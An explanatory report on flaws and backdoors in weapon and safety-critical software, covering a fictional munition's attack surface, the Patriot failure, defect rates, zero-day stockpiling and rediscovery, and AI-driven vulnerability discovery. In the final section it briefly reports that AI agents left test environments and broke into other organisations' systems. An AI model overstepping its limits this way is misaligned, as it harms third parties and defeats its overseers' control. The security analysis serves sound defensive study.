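# Hidden vulnerabilities and backdoors in weapons and other safety-critical software

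## What a hidden flaw is, and what weapon software consists of

Weapons, aircraft, cars and industrial plants run on software. In modern weapons, computers aim missiles, fly aircraft and keep pilots' oxygen at a safe level. Engineers call software safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or destroy property. These programs are large, many firms write parts of them, and hardly anyone examines the whole, so they contain flaws that neither the maker nor the buyer knows about. Most of these flaws are probably accidental, but a few are deliberate.

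Governments classify most details about weapons. One of the fuller public accounts is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even there, the auditors had to use a fictitious weapon to illustrate their points.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and backdoors

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could use to gain access to it or to change what it does. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability.

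People often use "exploit" loosely. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes a dictionary that uses the word both for the flaw and for the tool that takes advantage of it. It is better to distinguish the two, because a maker can remove a vulnerability by changing the code, but nobody can recall an exploit once people have copied it. A zero-day exploit can still work after someone has announced or discovered it, because the flaw stays open on every machine that has not received the fix. Vignard therefore goes too far in calling such exploits worthless at that point. GAO also points out that the public announcement of a fix gives attackers a roadmap.

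A backdoor is a hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behaviour, put there on purpose. Some are as simple as a secret password. Others stay inactive until triggered by a particular input or condition, such as a date, a position on the map, a certain radio message or a pattern in front of a camera. Until then the system works as the buyer expects, so a tester who never encounters the trigger will find nothing wrong.

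A backdoor is a flaw that someone introduced on purpose, and the code may not show that it was deliberate. Suppose a weapon is meant to accept new software only if the file carries a digital signature that only the maker can produce. The program has to reject files with an invalid signature and also files with no signature at all. A programmer might forget the second case, or might leave it out deliberately while being paid by a foreign intelligence service. The code would be the same either way, and a colleague who found the gap a year later would have every reason to think it was an oversight.

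This disguise helps the person who plants the gap avoid suspicion. There is no secret password to explain, and if the gap is discovered, the company will most likely fix it and move on. But anyone else who finds the gap can use it, possibly against the planter's own side, and a colleague may close it by chance while tidying the code. A backdoor that opens only to a secret key keeps others from using it, but it looks deliberate if found.

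Evidence that a flaw was deliberate therefore has to come from outside the code, such as who wrote the change, who approved it, and whether the same person left similar gaps elsewhere. Often no such evidence exists, so any count of known backdoors probably omits some that somebody filed as bugs. Repairing the flaw closes the matter if it was a mistake, but if it was a backdoor, the person who planted it may still work for the developer.

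### Safety and security

A safe system is protected against accidents caused by worn parts, storms, tired operators or honest mistakes in code. It can still be insecure, because security means protection against an adversary who searches for a weak point and chooses when to attack.

In 2015 researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. According to GAO, they entered through an internet-connected component and then reached the CAN bus, the internal network that links the units controlling the car's main functions. They could then shut off the engine and control the brakes. The attack did not depend on a worn part or a driver's error. Brakes that respond promptly to messages on the bus are safe as long as every message comes from the car itself, but that prompt response became dangerous once an outsider could send messages too.

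Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves and run machinery. GAO notes that their designers also originally assumed a trusted environment, and that many of these systems had no security controls. A warship may use them to run its engines and fire suppression.

Failure rates calculated for random faults don't apply to deliberate attacks. Suppose an aircraft has two independent height sensors, each of which fails at random on one flight in a thousand. Both fail together on about one flight in a million. But an attacker who knows of a flaw in the software that both sensors run can make both fail on a flight he picks, with a probability that may be close to 1. The failure of multiple units at once because they share a flaw is called a common-cause failure. The one-in-a-million figure excludes such failures because it assumes that the sensors fail independently.

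The US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), puts software safety under a military standard and cybersecurity under a separate instruction. But its definition of "failure" includes coding errors as well as cyber-attacks, jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. The supply chain here means all the outside code, tools, chips, data and models a maker uses to build and update a system.

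### An example: a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. The munition in the table and its suppliers are fictional. The prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the army, designs the airframe, buys most of the other parts and assembles the munition.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it | Where data enters |
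|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Films the ground | A commercial camera maker, with its own built-in software | Light from the scene; settings from the flight controller |
| Target-recognition model | Labels objects in the picture and gives each label a score | An AI company, which adapted a free model that others had trained on public images | Training images and labels before delivery; camera pictures in flight |
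| Flight controller | Steers, and passes on the command to arm the warhead | The prime contractor, using open-source autopilot code and a commercial chip | Sensor readings, the model's labels, the mission file |
| Radio link | Carries video to the operator and commands back | A military radio company | Any signal on its frequency; encryption keys |
| Satellite-navigation receiver | Supplies position and time | A commercial chip maker | Faint signals from satellites, or stronger ones from a transmitter nearby |
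| Mission-planning laptop | Holds the map, search area, time limit and target | A computer manufacturer; the planning program comes from the prime contractor | Maps, intelligence files, USB sticks, updates |
| Update server | Stores and sends out new software and new models | The prime contractor, on machines it rents from a cloud company | Files from every supplier; staff who log in |

Before a mission, a technician downloads the latest software from the update server to the laptop. The operator draws a search area on the map, sets a time limit and copies the mission file to the munition by cable. After launch, the receiver supplies the position and the camera supplies pictures. The model labels what is in the pictures, for instance "radar vehicle, 0.94", and the flight controller steers accordingly. The operator can watch the video and send an abort command as long as the radio link holds.

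The suppliers are invented, but the mixture is realistic. According to Defense Department reports that GAO reviewed, many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and are subject to its vulnerabilities. The proportion of such software may well rise. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires US military developers to give priority to existing, open-source and commercial software before they develop or acquire anything new. The instruction also classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function.

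Reusing a component saves money and time, and a widely used one may have had more scrutiny than a new one, but the buyer knows less about what is inside it. Defense officials told GAO that the offices that run weapon programmes may not know which industrial control systems their weapons contain. In the example, it is quite possible that nobody at the prime contractor has ever read the camera's built-in software or looked through the public images used to train the recognition model.

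### How an attacker can reach it

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data in or take data out. The last column of the table lists most of the munition's entry points. The video signal is an exit point, since anyone who can receive and decode it can see what the operator is looking at. GAO reports that the Pentagon's test office treats any exchange of information as a potential access point.

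Some of these points do not look like computer connections. Someone who paints a shape on a roof puts data into the munition through its camera. Someone with a transmitter on a hill can do the same through the navigation receiver, without touching the aircraft or knowing a password.

The munition itself never connects to the internet, a separation engineers call an air gap, but outside data can still reach it. USB devices and compact discs can carry data across the gap, radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside, and a weapon may connect to another system, such as an electrical system, that has an internet connection. GAO's auditors were not persuaded by several programme officials who said they felt weapons were more secure than other systems and noted that weapons typically had no direct internet connection.

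In 2013, thieves reached the payment system of the American retailer Target indirectly. The system had no direct connection to the internet, but it shared a network with other equipment, and the attackers got into that network through a refrigeration and air conditioning subcontractor. Similarly, an attacker who has altered a file on the munition's update server only has to wait for the normal routine, in which the technician downloads the file to the laptop and the operator transfers it to the munition by cable.

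An air gap is still worth having. It shuts out impatient attackers who have only an internet connection, and it makes it hard for other attackers to see whether their attack has worked. But it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the camera when it was delivered, because the attacker can activate it without a connection, using a trigger that the camera will pick up.

The Department of Defense also sorts attackers by their access, in definitions that GAO reproduces. An insider has authorisation to use the system, such as a username and password, and physical access to all or part of it. A near-sider has physical access but no authorisation; the department's example is a visitor touring a Navy ship. A remote user has neither. For the munition, the operator is an insider, the driver who delivers the crates is a near-sider, and the crew of an enemy jamming station are remote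 users. Protection against one group may not work against the others. GAO mentions a weapon that kept out remote users in a test, but not insiders or near-siders.

The scheme classifies people by whether they have authorisation and whether they have physical access, which gives four combinations. The department has names for three. The fourth is a person with authorisation but no physical access, such as the AI company's engineer who logs in to the update server from another country to deliver a new model. He may never see a munition, but his files end up in all of them. This position is not rare, because there are so many outside suppliers.

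### When the munition is an autonomous weapon

Under directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can also select and engage targets without the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general.

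The example munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the operator uses it. If the operator watches the video and picks out one truck, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the model tracks the truck and the flight controller steers the whole dive. If the operator sends it to search an area for any vehicle of a given type, it is autonomous. The hardware and software may be identical in both cases, and the only difference may be one setting in the mission file.

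The wording defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, and a semi-autonomous one by what its makers or users *intend*. A munition intended only for targets that an operator has picked could contain a flaw or backdoor that switches it to searching by itself. It would then be an autonomous weapon in the air, even though its paperwork described it as semi-autonomous.

Vignard reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed another definition, which counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This would not automatically exclude software that carries out cyber-attacks. The American directive excludes such software, along with mines. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, there was no internationally agreed definition, and much of the debate used the American wording of 2012. The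 2023 wording is almost the same. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it drops the word "human" before "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for a wider definition that would cover both the drone that delivers the explosive and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. Under that definition, the planning laptop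 in the example would be part of the weapon if it ran such software, and so would any flaw in it.

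## How accidental vulnerabilities get into weapon software

Programmers who write weapon software make much the same mistakes as programmers who write payroll systems. GAO's 2018 review noted that weapons share many of the vulnerabilities of other automated information systems. The example munition could easily contain several kinds of flaw even if nobody at its suppliers meant any harm.

### Memory errors

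Suppose the munition's radio software sets aside 64 bytes of memory for an incoming command. Each message begins with a number that gives its length, and the program copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. The operator's console sends only short messages, so the program works for years. Then a 200-byte message arrives, and the last 136 bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory.

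Engineers call this a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory may have held nothing important, or it may have held the munition's altitude limit. In the worst case, it held the address of the next instruction the processor would run. Random bytes there will probably crash the program, but a sender who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to take control of it.

C and C++, which are common in embedded devices, leave the size check to the programmer. They also allow a related mistake, where a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it after another part of the program has stored something else there.

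### Wrong assumptions about input and use

A program can handle memory correctly and still fail because its author expected different data. The munition's flight controller might accept any search area in the mission file, because the planning program on the laptop has already rejected impossible ones. If another company later writes a planning program without that check, the flight controller will accept impossible search areas from it.

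In some tests GAO reviewed, parts of a weapon system shut down when testers merely scanned it, sending simple queries to learn what was running. Testers stopped one test over safety concerns after a scan. GAO doesn't give the cause, but a likely one is that the software received messages its developers hadn't planned for.

Assumptions about how people will use a weapon can be just as dangerous. The best-documented case is the failure of a Patriot air defence battery in the Gulf War.

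### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 wounded. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire.

The fault that let the Iraqi Scud past the Patriot battery was an accidental design error, and no adversary had tampered with the software. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the fault to the weapons control computer, and the agency's auditors checked the Army's explanation against the program code.

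After the Patriot's radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The system then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around the predicted position. If the object appears inside the window, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it.

The Patriot computer's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict a position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, held only 24 bits, so the rest of the fraction was lost.

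GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error grows to about a third of a second:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

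The last column is the clock error multiplied by a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which is somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would not change the outcome. According to Patriot officials, the system could no longer track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent. That happened after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

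The designers had not expected anyone to run a Patriot for so long. They built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept their batteries in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so both changes made it larger.

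The Army knew about the drift before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was atypical, but they corrected the calculation and released new software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. They assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

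They could have calculated the number by simple proportion, since 20 percent in eight hours is 50 percent in 20 hours. Crews could then have restarted the computer every few hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

An enemy who knew about the drift could have exploited it without access to the computer, by firing at a battery that had been running for a day or more. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that Iraq knew.

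### Parts that work separately and fail together

Some vulnerabilities come from how the parts of a system work together. One weapon that GAO describes had role-based access control, which limits each user to the functions their job requires. But the system's internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in transit and log in as the administrator. The access control may have met its specification, and so may the internal network, if its designers assumed that everyone on it was trustworthy.

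New versions of software often create such conflicts, because a change in one part can break an assumption in another. *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes this problem in the American fighter. In fiscal year 2025 testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the performance of one software version, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration testing, which checks whether parts work together, and inadequate regression testing, which checks whether old functions still work after a change. The programme had planned three iterations of that version and needed at least thirteen.

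These were malfunctions, and DOT&E does not say that an attacker could have exploited them. But they show how often changes to a large program have effects its developers did not foresee.

### Reused components and unsafe settings

A commercial or open-source component brings its own mistakes into a weapon, and even one that worked safely in its original setting can be unsafe there. For example, a video library written for office computers might reasonably restart after a corrupt frame, but a restart during a munition's final dive could interrupt the camera feed for two seconds.

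Moving a developer's own code to new equipment can also cause problems. The F-35 programme set out to move existing functions to upgraded computers, but DOT&E reports that the latest version was still unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. To stabilise the new hardware, the programme had produced a reduced version that disabled some combat functions the older aircraft already had.

Default passwords are the simplest case, since the code may contain no error. A maker supplies a standard password so that a technician can first log in, and expects the buyer to change it. GAO found that multiple weapon systems ran commercial or open-source software with the default password still in place. Testers looked up the passwords online and gained administrator rights over that software. The supplier probably expected the weapon's developer to change the password, and the developer probably assumed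 somebody already had.

### How many defects remain

Larger programs have more places for mistakes. GAO's 2012 report *Joint Strike Fighter* put the F-35's software at over 24 million lines of code, of which 9.5 million ran on board the aircraft. That was about three times as much on-board code as in the F-22A and six times as much as in the F/A-18E/F.

Other published counts of the F-35's code differ. BAE Systems' *Software engineers play leading role in F-35 development* (2016) gives more than eight million lines for full operational capability, and 19FortyFive quotes a Bloomberg report of more than 20 million. The smaller count probably covers only the aircraft, and the larger one probably includes the ground systems too.

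Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines in delivered software. It also reports that a very strict development method, called cleanroom development, has brought the rate down to about 0.1. Multiplying these rates by GAO's line counts gives the following range:

| Defects per thousand lines | On-board code (9.5 million lines) | All code (24 million lines) |
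|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 950 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 24,000 |
| 25 | 237,500 | 600,000 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 250, so the table gives an order of magnitude at best. The rates are also old, and they describe software in general. Developers of flight software test more than most, so I expect the F-35's on-board code to be closer to the top of the table than the bottom. But even at the lowest rate, the aircraft would have hundreds of defects.

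A measured figure would be better, but outsiders don't have one, and the Pentagon may not have a good one either. In 2021 GAO found that the F-35 programme office had set no targets for software quality, which made it harder to judge whether the contractor's work was acceptable. Some failures also go unrecorded. According to DOT&E, pilots may have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but the maintenance system cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them.

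### Why only some defects are exploitable

Most defects are useless to an attacker. A rounding error in a fuel report, for example, may persist for years without giving anyone a way into the system. To exploit a defect, an attacker has to get data to the faulty code, and the resulting error has to do something he wants, usually at a time he chooses.

Whether an outsider can exploit the munition's buffer overflow depends on when the radio checks that a message carries a valid key. If the radio checks before it copies the message into memory, an outsider's long message never reaches the faulty code. If it copies first, the key gives no protection.

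GAO describes vulnerability chaining, in which an attacker combines several weaknesses that may each carry a low or moderate risk. For example, one defect might reveal where a program keeps its data in memory, and another might let the attacker write to that location. A review that examined each defect separately could reasonably put both at the bottom of the repair list.

If one defect in a hundred were exploitable, 9,500 defects would include 95 vulnerabilities and 950 would include nine or ten, and an attacker may need only one. The one-in-a-hundred share is an assumption for illustration, and the true share depends on how much of the code can be reached by outside data.

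Counting defects also misses some vulnerabilities. Researchers in the podcast *Predicting Software Assurance Using Quality and Reliability Measures* (2015) estimate that maybe over half of security vulnerabilities are also quality defects, meaning errors that ordinary quality control would count. The rest could include software that correctly follows an unsafe specification. Better programming reduces buffer overflows, but it won't help if the requirements omit encryption on the internal network. In *Software Assurance Measurement*, Woody and Ellison (2017) therefore want developers to measure whether the requirements and design address security, as well as whether the finished product meets them.

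### Code written by AI

Language models now write some of the code that programmers used to write by hand, and they can make the same mistakes. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 models. In each task, the model had to complete a piece of code and could do so either safely or unsafely. Veracode's scanner found a vulnerability in about 45 percent of the results.

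Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs by themselves) on 200 feature requests from open-source projects. One agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61 percent of the requests, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were secure. On those figures, roughly five out of six working solutions contained a vulnerability.

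Veracode chose tasks in which a known kind of vulnerability was possible, and Zhao and colleagues chose requests that had already led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so neither percentage is the rate for AI-written code in general. A fair comparison of people and models would give both the same ordinary tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates in 2026 may be quite different. The second result is still a warning against accepting code just because it works, since most of the insecure solutions would have passed a functional test.

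There is much less evidence about defence software. The Pentagon's instruction of September 2026 classes AI-generated code as unverified input, which shows that officials expect developers to use it, but the instruction gives no data on how often such code is flawed. The number of defects also depends on how much code is written. If a model made half as many mistakes per thousand lines as a human programmer, but a team used it to produce three times as much code, the finished weapon would contain one and a half times as many defects.

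## How long undisclosed vulnerabilities last: discovery, stockpiling and patching

Suppose a programmer wrote the buffer overflow in the munition's radio software in 2015. In 2019 a foreign intelligence service found it and told nobody. In 2024 a security researcher found the same flaw in a civilian radio that runs the same code and reported it to the maker. The maker released a patch (a corrected version of the code) a month later. The army's technicians installed the patch on the last munition in 2026.

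The flaw existed for eleven years, and an enemy could have used it during seven of them. It was a zero-day for the first five of those seven years. During the last two, anyone who had read the maker's announcement could have used it against munitions that had not yet been patched.

### How long a flaw stays secret

People who hold secret flaws rarely let anyone study them, but Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained one group's records for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The records, from exploit developers they call BUSBY, cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the vulnerabilities behind them. Ablon and Bogart considered the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

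Ablon and Bogart measured each flaw's lifetime from when BUSBY found it until somebody else made it public. By March 2016, outsiders had published 75 of the 207 flaws, BUSBY had disclosed eight, and 66 were still secret. The rest had disappeared when developers rewrote the code, were in products that nobody maintained any more, or had an uncertain status.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 flaws with suitable records stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. They used survival analysis, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because averaging only the flaws that had already become public would have given too low a figure. A quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half and half within about five years, but a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

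Many of the flaws had not yet become public, so to calculate the average, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond their data. They assumed that the risk of exposure stays constant from year to year, an assumption the five-year median doesn't need. Neither figure includes the time a flaw existed before BUSBY found it.

They also checked whether long-lived flaws had anything in common, such as the type of programming error or the operating system, and found no significant difference from shorter-lived ones. With only 127 cases, though, they could easily have missed one. An agency that wanted to keep only the flaws least likely to become public would have had little basis for choosing them.

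Two of their smaller categories matter for weapons. Thirteen of the flaws were in products that the maker no longer updated, and Ablon and Bogart call these "immortal" because they will never be patched. Another 21 were no longer in the latest version of a program because developers had rewritten the code for other reasons, but they could still be exploited in older versions. A weapon that runs a ten-year-old version of a commercial program could contain both kinds.

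### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. To estimate that risk, Ablon and Bogart divided their 14 years of records into one-year periods and calculated the share of stockpiled exploits that became public in each. The median was 5.76 percent. For 90-day periods it was 0.87 percent, and over all 14 years about 40 percent of the exploits became public. They point out that people can use the same data to support a high or a low rate by choosing a different period.

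Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate using a different measure. They collected 2,679 serious vulnerabilities reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7 percent of all these vulnerabilities, and 21.9 percent of those in Android.

OpenSSL had the lowest share of vulnerabilities found more than once, 3.5 percent, but its records were poor. Two teams independently found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after the flaw had been in OpenSSL for years. OpenSSL's own list credits only one team, so the data does not count even this famous case as a double discovery.

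If others find a share *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, then 100 × (1 − (1 − *r*)⁵) out of 100 will be known to others after five years:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly rate | Found by others within five years, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.76% | 26 |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival curve | about 13% | about 50 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 49 |
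| Herr and colleagues, Chrome only | 10.8% | 44 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | 71 |

The first two rows come from the same records, but one result is almost twice the other. This is partly because the yearly calculation includes flaws that a code rewrite had removed or whose status was uncertain, which lowers the published share. It also uses the median year, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it. The survival curve follows individual flaws over time, so it is the better guide to a five-year period. Quoting only the 5.7 percent therefore makes stockpiles look safer than RAND's data suggest.

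The match between the survival curve and Herr and colleagues' overall rate is partly a coincidence. Their five-year figure is an extrapolation, and in most of the double discoveries they recorded, the second came soon after the first. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9 percent of the flaws after one month, 9.5 percent after three months and 10.2 percent after a year. If discovery levelled off like that, others would find only about 13 of 100 flaws in five years, rather than 49.

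But the levelling-off has another likely cause. Once a maker has released a patch, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, so later rediscoveries mostly go uncounted. A flaw that a government keeps secret stays unpatched, and others can go on finding it for as long as the software is in use. A reasonable guess from the two studies is that, within five years, others find between a quarter and a half of the flaws that governments keep secret.

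That guess applies to browsers, phones and operating systems, which thousands of people search for flaws, often for a reward. Hardly anyone outside the prime contractor can read the munition's flight-controller code, and nobody offers members of the public a reward for finding flaws in it. A flaw there could easily last as long as the weapon. Enemies who have captured a munition or stolen the code have the strongest reason to look for it, and they will not report what they find.

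### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

An American agency might find a flaw in a commercial navigation chip used in both an American munition and an adversary's drones. Keeping the flaw secret may allow the agency to bring down the drones in a war. If it tells the chip maker, the maker can issue a patch that protects the munition, but the adversary may get the patch too.

In the United States, officials are supposed to settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, a board with members from intelligence agencies and civilian departments considers how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for espionage or war. Agreements with outside suppliers can limit what the government discloses.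 That could be a large gap, since one exploit developer told Ablon and Bogart of more than 18 companies that sold exploits in the American market alone.

Outsiders cannot check how well the board decides. Herr and colleagues found little public information about how many vulnerabilities the government holds, or what kind. Three months after the first version of their paper, they dropped their estimate that rediscovery of flaws kept by the government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the stock held by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. They dropped the result because no public research showed how the government's flaws differed from others.

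Supporters of stockpiling can make two arguments from low rediscovery rates. The first is that flaws may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, so reporting one flaw protects the public very little because an attacker can use another. The second is that flaws may be very hard to find, so an adversary probably won't find a given one. Ablon and Bogart set out both arguments and note that both could be true at once.

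The first argument depends on how many flaws a program contains, which experts disagree about. Ablon and Bogart cite Schneier for the view that vulnerabilities are plentiful, and the security specialist Dan Geer for the view that they are scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. If Geer is right, each reported flaw leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to use.

The rates in the table support keeping a flaw for a short time much better than keeping it for years. After one year, 94 of 100 flaws would still be secret at the lower headline rate and 87 at the higher one, so an agency that needs a flaw for one operation within the year can reasonably expect it to last. But if an agency holds 20 flaws and each faces an independent risk of discovery, the chance that others find at least one within a year is about 70 percent at the lower rate and 93 percent at the higher one.

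None of these figures measures how often a hostile service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what critics fear most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, but accepts that the study's figures, if typical, suggest a fairly low benefit from prompt disclosure. Nobody outside the services can say whether the discoveries of two hostile services overlap more or less than the data suggest. They might overlap more because the services look for the same kinds of flaw with similar methods. They might overlap less if the services behave like the private groups that Ablon and Bogart describe, which tend to stop searching a product once they have a few flaws in it.

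A low rediscovery rate does not reduce the risk of theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, and one of the leaked vulnerabilities made the WannaCry worm possible. A thief who copies a stockpile gets every flaw in it at once, including those that no other researcher would have found for ten years. The case for keeping a flaw secret should therefore depend on how well an agency can guard it, as well as on how hard it is to find.

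The decision is even harder for weapons, because they can take longer to patch. If a flaw in the navigation chip became public tomorrow, the maker of a phone with the same chip could probably send out a patch within weeks, but the army might need a year or more to update all its munitions. If an agency keeps the flaw secret until somebody else finds it, the army loses time it could have used to repair its weapons quietly.

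### What AI discovery changes

The RAND and Harvard figures come from a period when people did most of the searching, with help from automated testing tools. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

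This is a company's description of its own product. Anthropic responsibly gave technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already patched, so outsiders could not check the total. Even so, a flaw that survived for 27 years in carefully reviewed code is good evidence that human searchers had missed many flaws that a machine could find. By September several AI companies had also disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, which showed that AI could exploit flaws outside laboratory exercises.

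AI discovery probably shortens the time that flaws stay secret. Ablon and Bogart warned that researchers who used the same search techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Two rival agencies would be using the same techniques if they ran similar models over the same open-source code. If the yearly rate of rediscovery rose to 30 percent, a figure assumed for illustration, others would find 83 of 100 secret flaws within five years. An agency that relied on the 2017 rates would then be holding many flaws that its adversaries also knew about.

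Attackers may also need less time to build an exploit for a flaw. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a vulnerability, and they finished 71 percent of their exploits within a month. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, this delay has always slowed attackers, but it is substantially shorter now that Anthropic's model can build exploits itself.

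Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten". *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), which covers the speech, gives no supporting data or starting date for the increase. Stanton presumably meant discovered flaws, since nobody can count the hidden ones, and a rise in discoveries doesn't necessarily mean that programmers are making more mistakes.

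His other observation, which may matter more for weapons, is that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but AI can now chain seemingly insignificant ones into an effective attack. If a model can search thousands of minor flaws for a chain that works, an old backlog of unrepaired flaws becomes much more dangerous, even if it doesn't grow.

The US government has responded both defensively and offensively. A June 2026 executive order set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to Military Times, AI companies can volunteer to have the Defense Department scan their systems for vulnerabilities before release. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said companies might give the government 30 days to examine models that could serve as weapons. He suggested that officials could use that time to find weak points in electricity grids and public hospitals.

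Thirty days is long enough to find flaws but often too short to repair them. The arrangement is also voluntary, and it gives the Defense Department early knowledge of flaws it might prefer to keep secret. For each flaw, officials would face the VEP's central question of whether to disclose it or keep it secret. A board could hardly discuss thousands of flaws one by one in a month, so officials would need general rules, such as automatically reporting every flaw in hospital software.

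The Pentagon also reportedly wants AI tools for attack, which would map China's power grids and utilities, look for weak points in their software, and then add possible targets, such as power stations near data centres, to war plans. This account comes from Haqqin.az, an Azerbaijani news site relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. The Pentagon declined to comment. Dennis Wilder, a former American intelligence official, compared the method to a burglar trying front doors at night until he finds one unlocked, and said AI could greatly increase the number of doors.

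If the report is accurate, the plan would give the Pentagon a reason to keep many more flaws secret, and for longer. A war plan may sit unused for years, and the flaws it relies on are useful only until someone fixes them. Yet the same kind of AI tool makes Chinese engineers more likely to find those flaws first. Some of the flaws may also be in industrial equipment that American utilities and warships use, and keeping those secret would leave both countries exposed.

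### Why repairs take so long

A patch protects a weapon only after it is installed. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. When testing takes that long, the programme must either leave a publicly known flaw in the weapon for months or install a patch it has not fully tested.

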